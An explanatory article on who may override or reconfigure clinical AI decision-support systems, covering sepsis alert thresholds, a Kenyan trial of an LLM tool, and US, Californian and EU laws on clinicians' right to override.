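# Who may override or reconfigure clinical AI decision-support systems

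## What the systems do, and who can change or reject their output

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a prediction, classification, warning or recommendation to inform a decision about a patient's care. It usually runs inside the electronic medical record, the program in which staff write notes and order drugs and tests, so physicians and nurses see its output in the middle of other work. The company that supplies the system (the maker) and the hospital or clinic that installed it settle much of what the clinician will see in advance. The clinician then decides what to do, and the patient may refuse the treatment that follows.

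A California act signed on 30 September 2026 applies the term to AI whose output "aids clinical decisionmaking related to timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment" (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). In 2016, the US Congress removed some decision-support functions from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which ones. According to a summary of the guidance by CITI Program, an American provider of research training, the excluded software supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.

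### Three kinds of system

The simplest systems apply a fixed rule. A drug-interaction checker, for example, holds a list of drug pairs that are dangerous together, each graded by severity. Certain antibiotics, for instance, strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, so the patient may bleed. When a physician orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's medication list and displays a warning if it finds a listed pair. ONC, the federal office that certifies medical-record software, requires the warning to appear before the physician completes the order, under *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (computerised provider order entry, or ordering on screen). Developers decide how the warning looks and may follow their customers' preferences. People choose the pairs and grades; the software does not learn them from data. The drug references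 that supply the lists sometimes differ.

Other systems estimate a risk, often the risk of sepsis. The 2024 edition of *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to an infection begins to damage its own organs. A sepsis model, such as the one that the record-system company Epic supplies to American hospitals, uses readings that staff already collect, including temperature, heart rate and blood results, to calculate a score for each patient. The system issues an alert when the score reaches a set threshold.

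The maker of a sepsis model must first choose a definition of sepsis, because the model is trained on past patients labelled septic or not septic, and specialists have changed their minds about the label. *Sepsis Definitions* quotes the group that revised the definition in 2016 as conceding that no simple and unambiguous criteria identify a septic patient. *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Electronic Health Records* explains that the 2001 definition required an infected patient to have at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast heartbeat. The 2016 definition is based on organ failure. A model trained on one set of labels will score some patients differently from a model trained on the other, and a hospital cannot undo that by changing the threshold.

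A language model can comment on almost anything in the notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested one such tool, AI Consult, in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, do most of the work there. As an officer types the history, diagnosis and plan, the record system removes the patient's identifying details and sends the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the officer asking. The reply is marked green for no issue, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, describes a red comment that helped a clinician spot an unnecessary antibiotic and remove it from the prescription.

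The trial switched AI Consult on for 52 officers and off for 51. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officer had the tool and for 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the confidence interval included no effect. OpenAI reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors across 39,849 visits in the earlier study. Both findings can be true, because a documented error does not always lead to treatment failure. The randomised trial is the better guide to what happens to patients, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that its results apply only to the model version it used.

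### Overriding and reconfiguring

Overriding an output means "making a decision contrary to such output", in the words of the *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill. Reconfiguring the system changes how it behaves in future cases. This can involve changing its threshold, who receives its alerts, its instructions, its model version, or whether it runs. A physician who prescribes an antibiotic despite a warning that it interacts with warfarin has overridden the warning, which will still appear for the next patient prescribed both drugs. If the hospital's pharmacy committee removes that pair from the system's list of interactions, no physician there will see the warning again.

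American certification rules separate the power to reconfigure a system from the power to override it. ONC requires that the severity level of drug interaction warnings be adjustable, but only by identified users or system administrators. The official test procedure, ONC's *2015 Edition §170.315(a)(4) Drug-Drug, Drug-Allergy Interaction Checks for CPOE* (2016), checks that an unauthorised user cannot change the level. Since September 2017, makers have self-declared that their products comply.

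Some products also let users suppress warnings, within limits that somebody else sets. NextGen's *Minimum Interaction Level Types*, a page from the manual of an American record system, lists a setting that determines which grades of interaction warning users may suppress. The manual for PCC's paediatric software explains how a practice can turn off a category of warning for everyone or only for certain roles. Its example is a pop-up with the message that methylphenidate and Concerta belong to the same drug class, which some practices find more distracting than helpful. Switching that off is sensible, but physicians cannot override a warning they never see, so whoever controls the settings also partly controls how much clinicians can accept or reject.

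Overriding is also less clear-cut in practice than the definition suggests. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the Kenyan trial. Agweyu and colleagues report that the officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The number of overrides is therefore 232 or 805, depending on whether partial compliance counts as one. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and thought the officers' response unjustified in 716. In at least 484 of those 716, the officers had followed some or all of the advice, since they ignored it altogether in only 232 cases.

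### One alert, from the maker to the patient

Suppose a sepsis model flags a patient on a surgical ward. The maker has already chosen the past patients whose data trained the model, the definition of sepsis, the inputs and the version now running, and has probably supplied a default threshold. The hospital may keep that threshold or choose another. It decides whether the alert goes to the bedside nurse, the physician on call or a team monitoring several wards on screen. It may also want to suppress alerts for patients already receiving antibiotics.

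The hospital then decides how easily users can override the alert. A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss, perhaps after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the action unless someone else, such as a pharmacist, authorises it. Hard stops suit drug orders better than sepsis scores because an order is an action the software can block.

Whoever receives the alert may or may not go to the patient. A nurse can usually examine the patient, call a physician and start whatever the hospital's protocol allows. A physician can order tests, prescribe antibiotics or conclude that the alert is wrong. If the physician proposes treatment, the patient, or a relative if the patient is too ill, can agree to it or refuse. Refusing treatment does not stop the model from scoring the patient. In the Kenyan trial, patients were told when they gave consent that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but they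 never saw its interface and did not know whether their own officer had it.

| Stage | Who usually decides | What they can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Model and defaults | Maker | Training data, definition of the condition, inputs, model version, default threshold |
| Local settings | Hospital | Threshold, recipients, soft or hard stop, whether the system runs |
| Response to one alert | Physician or nurse, within the limits of their licence | Whether to follow the output, follow part of it or override it; seldom the settings |
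| Treatment | Patient or representative | Whether to accept the treatment; seldom whether the system runs |

Real arrangements are often more complicated than those in the table. AI Consult used a model from OpenAI and a record system from EasyClinic, while Penda built the tool itself. Written instructions defined what the model should classify as yellow or red. Penda was therefore both the tool's maker and a clinic operator, but it depended on two other companies' products. A new model version, an update to the record system or an edit to the instructions could have changed the advice on an officer's screen. During the trial, a configuration error in the record system briefly switched the tool on for some officers in the comparison group, and Agweyu and colleagues logged 45 protocol breaches as a result.

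### Choosing a threshold: an invented example

This example uses invented numbers. A hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 70 develop sepsis. It is choosing between two thresholds for its sepsis model.

| Threshold | Alerts | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 428 | 56 | 14 | 372 |
| High | 121 | 28 | 42 | 93 |

The low threshold catches 80% of sepsis cases, and roughly one alert in eight is correct. The high threshold catches 40%, and nearly one alert in four is correct. Moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 28 more cases and adds 279 false alarms, or about ten for each extra case. This is worse than the low threshold's overall average of between six and seven false alarms per case, because the additional alerts come from patients with lower scores, who are less likely to have sepsis. The ten-to-one rate is the one that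 matters for the decision, because the hospital would find the first 28 cases at either threshold.

A statistician can produce all of these counts and still not know which threshold to recommend, because the choice depends on how the benefit of catching a case compares with the harm of a false alarm. Per 1,000 admissions, the low threshold catches 28 more cases and raises 279 more false alarms, so it is better if catching one more case matters more than avoiding about ten false alarms. Suppose that each false alarm takes ten minutes of a nurse's time. The low threshold then requires about 46 extra hours of nursing time, or 100 minutes for each additional case, which many hospitals would gladly accept. Suppose instead that each false alarm takes the only physician on duty away from other sick patients for half an hour, and sometimes leads to unnecessary antibiotics. A small hospital might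 then reasonably choose the high threshold, even though it would miss 42 cases instead of 14. A large intensive care unit could reasonably choose the low threshold based on the same counts.

The benefit may also be smaller than 28 extra cases. If the staff had already suspected sepsis in half of them, the lower threshold alerts them to only 14 new ones, with about twenty false alarms for each. Clinicians may also respond less as alerts multiply. If they act on 90% of correct alerts at the high threshold but only 45% at the low one, about 25 patients with sepsis get attention because of an alert at either threshold, and the hospital gains nothing from the 307 additional interruptions. Whoever sets the threshold may therefore change how often clinicians override alerts without changing their right to do so.

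The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms also depends on how common sepsis is among a hospital's patients. In a hospital where only 35 admissions in 1,000 develop sepsis, a model that caught the same shares of cases and raised false alarms at the same rates would produce about 21 false alarms for each extra case it caught. A default that made sense where the maker tested it could produce too many false alarms there to justify the extra cases caught.

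### Where people disagree

People disagree about what should happen when a clinician has looked at the patient and still disagrees with the system's output. Some think the clinician's judgement should prevail. Others think that where the system has the better record, the clinician should defer to it or at least give a reason for overriding it. Hardly anyone argues that a clinician should follow the output without looking at the patient. The new California law, as published on GovBuddy, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement. It has no provision on who sets the threshold.

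It remains an open question who should set the rules that apply to all cases. The maker knows the model and may have results from many hospitals. The hospital knows its staffing and its own patients, and clinicians know which alerts waste their time. Missed cases and needless antibiotics harm patients, who at present have the least say. When a patient is harmed because the threshold was too high, or because a physician dismissed a correct alert or trusted a wrong one, the loss may fall on the patient, the physician, the hospital or the maker. A party that can change the settings without bearing the loss from errors has less reason to choose them carefully.

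## The view that the treating clinician decides

Nurses' unions and some legislators want the law to give the final decision to the licensed clinician treating the patient. California's legislature passed two of their bills at the end of August 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which protects clinicians' ability to use their judgement, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have stopped employers from punishing them for doing so. A bill in the US Senate combines the two protections. Physicians' organisations have been less supportive, and the California Medical Association opposed AB 2575.

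### The case for the clinician

A model can use only what somebody has entered in the record. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for a man with a fast heartbeat and rapid breathing. His nurse knows he has just got back into bed after physiotherapy. She may still be wrong about him, but she has evidence the model lacks.

The record can also mislead because of how a hospital treated its earlier patients. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a hospital that trained several models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data had died less often than other patients, but only because pneumonia is so dangerous for them that they automatically received extra care, which the data did not show.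 A physician treating an asthmatic patient would probably see the mistake, but the model's accuracy did not reveal it.

Supporters also argue that because physicians have to answer for their decisions as licence holders, they must be free to make them. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), existing law allows only licensed human beings to practise medicine in the state and requires physicians to treat patients with the skill and care of reasonably careful colleagues. The board can discipline a physician, but not a sepsis model, for falling short of that standard. Liz Ortega, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, told the committee that employers press staff to defer to AI and that those staff risk being blamed when its advice fails.

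Nurses add that they already catch other people's mistakes. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, calls nurses "the last line of defense for our patients". This check is useful only if nurses can act on it, because a nurse who must follow every alert cannot correct the wrong ones.

The benefit of letting the treating clinician override the system depends on how often she is right when she disagrees with it. Suppose a system gives wrong advice for 10 patients in 100. If nurses override it for 6 of those 10, and also for 3 of the 90 patients whose advice was correct, the number of wrong decisions falls from 10 to 7. If they override correct advice for 8 patients instead of 3, it rises to 12. The argument from bedside knowledge therefore depends partly on these error rates. The licence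 argument does not, because someone who holds it could accept a few more errors in order to have a person who is accountable for each decision.

Clinicians who are free to override a system may still follow it when it is wrong. The committee's analysis describes a calculator, developed in 2007, that estimated whether a woman who had already had a caesarean could safely give birth vaginally. It predicted lower success for Black and Latino patients than for similar white patients, and the committee reports that doctors performed more caesareans on them as a result. The doctors did so even though the calculator only gave an estimate and the decision was still theirs. Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, similarly conceded that human involvement is no "panacea", citing an experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate. Clinicians need both the right to override a system and the knowledge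 of when to do so, and the Senate bill is meant to provide both.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate bill, S. 2997, on 9 October 2025, and it went to the health and labour committee. It applies to hospitals, school nurses' offices and health insurers. It protects physicians who treat patients at a hospital that doesn't employ them, and insurance staff who decide whether a plan will pay for treatment. The bill covers software that applies clinical guidelines as well as software trained on data, so it would probably include many drug-interaction checkers.

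Section 101 of the bill requires each employer to adopt and follow a policy that lets a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if, in the professional's own judgement at that moment, doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. A nurse who dismisses an alert for that reason has used the right properly even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. The bill does not define "timely". A nurse who has to wait an hour for someone to approve her decision clearly does not have a timely override, but it is less clear whether a five-minute phone call would be too long a delay.

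The right to override also covers only decisions that the professional is licensed to make. A nurse may conclude that an alert is wrong and decline to act on it, but this does not give her the power to cancel a physician's order for antibiotics.

The employer must tell staff that the software is in use and that they can override it. Training must cover how and when to override it, how its makers developed it, and where it may be biased or otherwise limited. Staff and their unions must also have a way to report outputs that staff often have to override.

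A record system can log who dismissed which alert and when. The bill calls this override data and forbids sharing it if it concerns a named professional or a group so small that others could work out who is in it. Three nurses who cover a ward at night would probably be such a group. An employer may still share the data to explain a decision to the patient, or in a legal case about malpractice, negligence or another breach of law. The employer may also review how well the system performs.

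The clause does not specify who the employer is barred from sharing override data with. If the ban covers ward managers, the hospital will struggle to identify a nurse who dismisses every correct alert. If it covers only outsiders, a manager can rank nurses by how often they disagree with the software, and staff may learn to disagree less. Congress would have to clarify whom the ban covers for the protection to be of much use, because hospitals need to study overrides in some form to learn whether their alerts are any good.

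Each employer must set up a joint committee that has at least as many non-managers as managers and includes any union that represents the staff. The committee meets at least once a quarter, advises on policy for the software and reports what it finds. The employer must review the reports but need not adopt them, so management could refuse if nurses on the committee argued for a higher alert threshold.

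Section 201 of the bill forbids employers to retaliate against a professional for an override that meets the conditions in section 101. Retaliation includes dismissal, a worse schedule, a bad evaluation, a lost promotion and loss of the right to admit patients. Section 202 protects people who complain, testify or discuss a possible violation with a colleague.

The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeat violation. A professional could also sue, and the court could order temporary reinstatement while the case continued. Statutory damages would be $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation for an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 if the retaliation was for a complaint.

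The bill takes its burden of proof for complaints to the department from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The worker has to show that the override contributed to the employer's action. The employer then avoids liability only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This favours the worker, since employers rarely state their reasons for giving someone bad shifts.

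The bill does not protect a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. A patient could therefore sue over a careless override that the hospital might be unable to punish if the nurse sincerely judged it appropriate. Supporters can reply that the right to override is worth little if a manager can punish a nurse for any override the manager disagrees with. But a hospital also has a duty to patients, and it should not have to wait for a lawsuit before dealing with a nurse whose sincere judgement is poor.

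### California's AB 1979

California's AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a system's output informs a patient's care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sheppard.

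The act's text, as reproduced on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site, does not list the steps that count as reasonable. A hospital would have trouble defending an alert that nobody can dismiss, or a rule that nurses must carry out every recommendation. It could more easily defend a box for entering the reason for an override. The act does not require training, a joint committee or limits on override data, and it does not ban retaliation. It protects the ability to override without requiring anyone to use it. A physician who accepts every recommendation unread may fall below the standard of care, even though the hospital may have met its own duty by leaving her free to disagree.

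The act prohibits hospitals from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. If the law requires a physician to make a diagnosis, for instance, software may not make it alone. AI also may not direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing a reserved function, so a hospital could not have an app talk an untrained assistant through an assessment that only a nurse may carry out. Trainees working towards a licence may use such tools under supervision. The rules do not cover appointment reminders and other messages that involve no professional judgement.

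The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over a physician who violates the act, and licensing boards can ask a court to stop a violation that amounts to practising without a licence. But the act itself sets no penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, though other laws may.

Sponsors began with a far stricter version. National Nurses United issued a fact sheet on an early version that would have kept AI out of patient assessments, diagnoses, hand-offs between staff and other work requiring a licensed professional's judgement. Read literally, it would have ruled out much of the software hospitals already use. Legislators then rewrote the duty several times.

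| Version of AB 1979 | What a hospital had to do or avoid |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Not use AI for activities that require a licensed professional's judgement |
| 23 April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the output, and that a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July 2026 | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgement |
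| Signed 30 September 2026 | The same duty, with a narrower definition of the systems it covers |

Hospitals objected most sharply to the word "ensure" in the April version of AB 1979. In *Vote NO on AB 1979*, Farouk (2026) argued for the California Hospital Association that the duty fell on the wrong party, since only the clinician can exercise independent judgement but the hospital would break the law if she didn't. He added that the bill defined clinical decisions so broadly that almost any task involving AI might fall under it, from a deterioration score to a discharge summary.

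Farouk was right that a hospital cannot know whether a physician who agreed with an alert had thought about it or just clicked. But the hospital can fairly be held responsible for how many patients she sees, whether the screen lets her decline and whose approval she needs, since it decides these things and she has no control over them.

The July wording largely follows that division, because the hospital must take reasonable steps to preserve the ability and the professional decides whether to use it. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended act. The change was a setback for the act's sponsors, because the final text no longer forbids decisions that rest solely on an output. If a tired physician approves whatever the system recommends, the hospital can point out that she was free to refuse.

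### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

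This goes further than AB 1979 in one respect, because a maker that sells a system with no way to reject its output breaks the law regardless of what the hospital does. It gives less help to a nurse who can override the system but whose manager complains each time she does. A hospital that put her in charge of oversight without the authority to reject the system's output would breach Article 26, but neither article bans retaliation, so she would have to look for that protection in other laws.

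None of this binds makers or hospitals yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

### AB 2575 and the veto

AB 2575 would have protected California health workers against their employers, which AB 1979 does not do. As passed, it barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's overriding a system's output or relying on it (GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the text). The protection for reliance, which the Senate bill does not include, would have helped a nurse whose employer bought the software, told her to use it and then blamed her when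 it was wrong. Another clause limited the defences available to makers and hospitals when a patient sued.

Under the ban's exceptions, workers still had to meet the standard of care, stay within their licence, exercise independent judgement and follow the employer's written policies. The legislature excluded from these duties any policy that required a worker to accept an output or refrain from overriding it. Otherwise, a hospital could have defeated the ban by adopting a written policy that workers must follow alerts.

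A worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who handles disputes over pay and retaliation. The commissioner could consider the employer's other reasons, including an alleged failure to meet the standard of care, but did not have to decide whether that failure had occurred. The commissioner's finding would not settle a malpractice suit or a case against the worker's licence.

Opponents thought the bill, which was meant to protect patients, would stop hospitals from correcting bad care. In the California Hospital Association's letter *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians' groups and insurers objected to "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. In the coalition's view, a hospital could be held liable for using discipline or peer review, in which physicians examine a colleague's work, to address a wrong override. Early drafts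 partly deserved this criticism. In April, a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, also worried that the language would shield employees from professional accountability.

The charge was too strong by the time the bill reached its final form. In April, committee amendments had added the word "solely" and three professional duties that the ban would not affect. The Senate amended the bill three more times after the coalition wrote on 18 August. The final text listed seven duties, including compliance with medical staff bylaws, and let an employer give other reasons for its actions. It still did not make clear whether a hospital could discipline someone for an override that was itself the mistake.

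Opponents also got whole sections removed. The April version would have required hospitals to give staff written details of each system, including how its makers had tested it and a notice that the worker could override it. The coalition called this paperwork without value. An earlier draft had barred technology that would "replace or limit" professional judgement. Three groups, including the technology trade association TechNet, objected that radiologists already use software for some tumour screening and welcome it. That was a good objection, but dropping the notice was a greater loss, since staff who do not know they may override a system are unlikely to do so.

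According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, Newsom gave two reasons for the veto. He thought that the "solely" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

The first criticism is fair, although "solely" was added among changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. An employer can almost always point to another reason, such as late notes or a complaint from a relative, so a worker would struggle to prove that the override was the only one. The Senate bill's test, whether the override contributed, would have been easier to use.

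The bill's sponsors could answer the other criticism by pointing out that the text did not ask the commissioner to decide whether care had been adequate. In practice, the commissioner might have had to decide that anyway. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert, the patient deteriorates and the hospital suspends her for poor care. She says she is being punished for the override, while the hospital says it is punishing negligence. Both are describing the same act, so the commissioner can hardly tell whether the hospital's reason is honest or a pretext without some view of whether a competent nurse would have dismissed the alert.

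Legislators could fix this without abandoning the idea. A panel of nurses and physicians could advise the commissioner on the clinical question, or the law could protect any override for which the worker recorded a plausible clinical reason at the time. Under the second option, the commissioner wouldn't have to decide whether the override was correct, but someone would still have to judge whether the reason was plausible. Holland & Knight report that Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

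He did sign a more general law, SB 947, which applies from July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the output of software alone, and requires a person to corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a hospital used a program to score nurses on how often they overrode alerts, it could not dismiss the lowest scorer on the score alone. The law would not prevent the dismissal if a manager had noticed the overrides himself.

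### Whether staff can use the right

A hospital can allow clinicians to disagree with a system but make disagreeing so slow or risky that they seldom try. The most obvious obstacle is having to get permission. Suppose a hospital's protocol tells nurses to draw blood whenever the sepsis alert goes off, unless a physician agrees to skip it. The hospital could claim to comply with AB 1979 because the physician, "a licensed health care provider", retains independent judgement. The nurse could reply that she is licensed too and that the patient is in her care. The act does not settle which of them is right. AB 2575 would have strengthened the nurse's position, because she would not have had to obey a policy that forbids overriding, but the hospital could still have argued that its protocol only required her to phone a physician.

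Requiring a call is sometimes sensible. A nurse may not know why a physician wants the test, and a second opinion can catch her mistakes as well as the software's. Whether the rule works well depends on how long the call takes and what happens in the meantime. It does little harm if the physician answers within a few minutes, but if nobody answers for an hour, the nurse will draw the blood.

The time an override takes has a similar effect even where nobody needs permission. The invented hospital from the previous section had a low threshold that produced 372 false alarms per 1,000 admissions. Suppose a nurse needs five minutes to accept an alert, because the software has already prepared the orders, and fifteen to override it, because she must examine the patient and write down her reasons. Overriding all the false alarms would take 62 more hours than accepting them. On a busy night she will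 accept some alerts that she doubts, and the hospital's records will show those as agreement.

Batch approval is a more extreme form of this. Someone who must approve 60 recommendations in an hour has a minute for each, which is enough time to sign it but not to check it. The Senate bill's protection for insurance reviewers matters here, because a reviewer may have a queue of requests and no patient in the room. AB 1979 doesn't mention workload or time, but it might help if a court held that reasonable steps include a reasonable workload.

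The remaining obstacle is fear of a reprimand from a manager or a lawsuit from a patient. Supporters of the California bills believed this fear was justified, but they gave legislators little evidence of how common the problem is. The California Labor Federation cited an estimate that 65% of US hospitals use AI tools, most often to predict how inpatients will fare. That estimate does not show how many nurses wanted to override an output and could not. Neither the union's press release nor the letters of support that the Assembly committee quotes include a count of staff punished for overriding.

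The dispute at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian hospital and insurance group, shows that the issue matters to nurses, but not how often the problem occurs. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser's hospitals over the use of AI in the days after the bills passed. The nurses may have picketed because managers overrule them, because they expect to be overruled, or because they fear for their jobs. The president of California's labour federation argued for AB 2575 partly by saying that AI tools should "not replace our jobs". Kaiser had opposed AB 1979 unless it was amended, and the Medical Board lists both Kaiser and Epic, the maker of the sepsis model, as opponents of the July version.

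Clinicians do disagree with software in some settings, even when it marks its advice as critical. In the Kenyan trial, officers ignored 232 of 1,000 red alerts altogether. But those officers were reviewing their own orders, and the result may not carry over to an American ward, where a nurse must answer to a physician and follow a protocol.

Hospitals' own systems can record how long overrides take, how many need a second person's approval, and whether staff override less at the end of a shift or when the ward is full. A low override rate on a quiet afternoon suggests that staff agree with the alerts. But if the rate falls by half whenever the ward is short of nurses, some staff are probably accepting alerts because they are too exhausted to override them.

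A clinician can override only the alert in front of her, even if she has time, permission and no fear of her manager. If the sepsis model wrongly flags every patient who has just had physiotherapy, she can dismiss each alert, but to stop them she must persuade the hospital to change the settings.

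## The view that the hospital sets the rules

Many specialists in medical computing think the hospital running a system should control how it behaves. Clinicians would still decide what to do about each patient, but the hospital would set the threshold for alerts, choose who receives them, and be able to switch the system off. *Proposed Policy Positions*, a draft from the American Medical Informatics Association, calls for "institutional governance bodies exercising authority over AI use". Several laws already imply that hospitals have this authority, because they hold hospitals responsible for monitoring systems made by outside companies.

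### The case for the hospital

Suppose 200 nurses each see one false sepsis alert a month for a patient who has just returned from physiotherapy. Each nurse dismisses the alert and thinks no more about it. The hospital's records contain 2,400 such alerts a year, enough for an analyst to notice the pattern and work out how to prevent them.

The hospital can also find out what happened to a patient after an alert. A nurse who dismisses an alert at the end of a night shift may never learn whether the patient had sepsis, but the hospital can link the alert to her response, the blood results and the patient's later condition. It loses track of patients who fall ill after discharge and go elsewhere, but it still knows more about outcomes than any one nurse, and usually more than the system's maker, which has only the information its customers send back.

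Hospitals often run several systems at once. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), an essay from Johns Hopkins University's business school, describes tools from different makers that produce overlapping alerts and conflicting recommendations in the same record system. It cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. A maker cannot turn off a competitor's product, so if two systems both warn that a patient is deteriorating, the hospital has to decide which one to keep.

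A hospital can also hold its staff to one standard. If one nurse draws blood after every sepsis alert and another never does, a patient's care depends on who is on shift. A protocol can specify what both nurses should examine before they accept or dismiss an alert, without forbidding either response.

AMIA adds that it is unrealistic to rely on each clinician to detect a faulty algorithm at the bedside, because clinicians are trained in medicine, not computation, and have limited information during any one encounter. A hospital can employ a statistician to look for the fault and, if necessary, switch the system off for everyone, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alert.

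### How a hospital governs a system

AMIA divides the institution's work into two "loops". In the governance loop, someone approves a system for use and decides what evidence it needs. In the learning loop, someone monitors the system, manages updates and answers for the results when the model changes. AMIA does not specify who these people should be. The table shows how the invented hospital from the earlier sections might divide the powers over its sepsis model.

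| Power | Who holds it | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the system | Committee of nurses, physicians, a pharmacist and a data analyst | A department explains what the system is for and who will act on its alerts |
| Judge its accuracy | Data analyst, with physicians who review records | The model runs on the hospital's own patients |
| Set the threshold and recipients | Committee | Ward managers estimate the staff time available |
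| Oversee it from day to day | Named owner, a physician who treats sepsis | The committee appoints her and a deputy |
| Change a setting | Committee | The analyst tests the change on past cases |
| Suspend the system | Owner or deputy | Nothing |
| Restart it | Committee | The analyst finds the fault and repeats the test |

The committee can review only the systems it knows about. A department may ask for a new one, but the company that supplies the record system may also add one in a routine update. Holland & Knight therefore advises health companies to begin with an inventory of where they use AI in clinical decisions. For each system, the committee should ask who will act differently because of its alerts, since the hospital has no reason to turn on a system if nobody can answer.

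To validate a sepsis model locally, an analyst first runs it on last year's admissions, while physicians read a sample of the records and decide which patients had sepsis. She then runs it on current patients for three months without showing anyone the results, because alerts change how staff treat patients. A patient who receives antibiotics early because of an alert may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis, so a useful alert would look like a false alarm.

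She also checks when each alert would have appeared. An alert that comes an hour after a physician has ordered antibiotics counts as a caught case, but it would have changed nothing. Finally, she compares results for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, since a good average can hide poor results for one group.

Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients a month. The low threshold from the earlier example produces 428 alerts, or about 14 a day, and the high one produces 121, or about four a day. If the hospital's emergency response team can see ten extra patients a day, it cannot answer every alert at the low threshold. The committee could choose the high threshold and accept more missed cases, or keep the low one and send alerts to ward nurses, who would call the team only for patients who worried them. The second option would save the team's time but take up the nurses',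 so the committee needs to hear from the wards before it votes.

A nurse reports false sepsis alarms after physiotherapy. The analyst finds that 60 of last month's 372 false alarms came within half an hour after a session, but so did two of the 56 correct alerts. Holding alerts back for half an hour after each session would spare staff 60 interruptions but delay the response to two patients with sepsis. The committee might agree to the delay only when a fast heartbeat and rapid breathing explain the high score, and keep immediate alerts for patients whose blood pressure has fallen. It records the old setting and the reason for the change, and the analyst checks the results a month later.

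A missed case produces no alert, so it doesn't appear in the alert log. Somebody has to find the patients who developed sepsis and check whether the model flagged them. The hospital expects to catch about 56 of 70 cases a month at the low threshold. A fall to 53 may well be chance, but a fall to 40 almost certainly has another cause, which could be a new laboratory machine, a different mix of patients or a new model version. The owner should investigate.

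If an update triples the number of alerts overnight, the system's owner or her deputy should be able to switch it off without waiting for the committee's next meeting. She must also tell the wards, because nurses used to the alerts may otherwise take their absence as a sign that nobody has sepsis. Restarting the system can wait for a meeting, because staff can check patients by hand in the meantime.

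### Duties to look for bias under American law

California's SB 503 requires hospitals to monitor some of their AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), makers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", meaning harms to a person's access to care, quality of care or health that result from a protected characteristic, such as race. The hospital must regularly monitor any system it identifies and take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to reduce the risk. Holland & Knight report that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

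The maker must try to reduce the risk too, and must give the hospital the information it needs to do its part. That information includes the system's intended uses, the types of data used to train it, how the maker tested it and how the hospital should monitor it. Where demographic data exist, the maker must describe how well the training data represent different groups. The maker must provide this information at the first sale or on request, whichever comes first, and again after a material update. The analyst could then compare the patients in the training data with the hospital's own before the committee decides.

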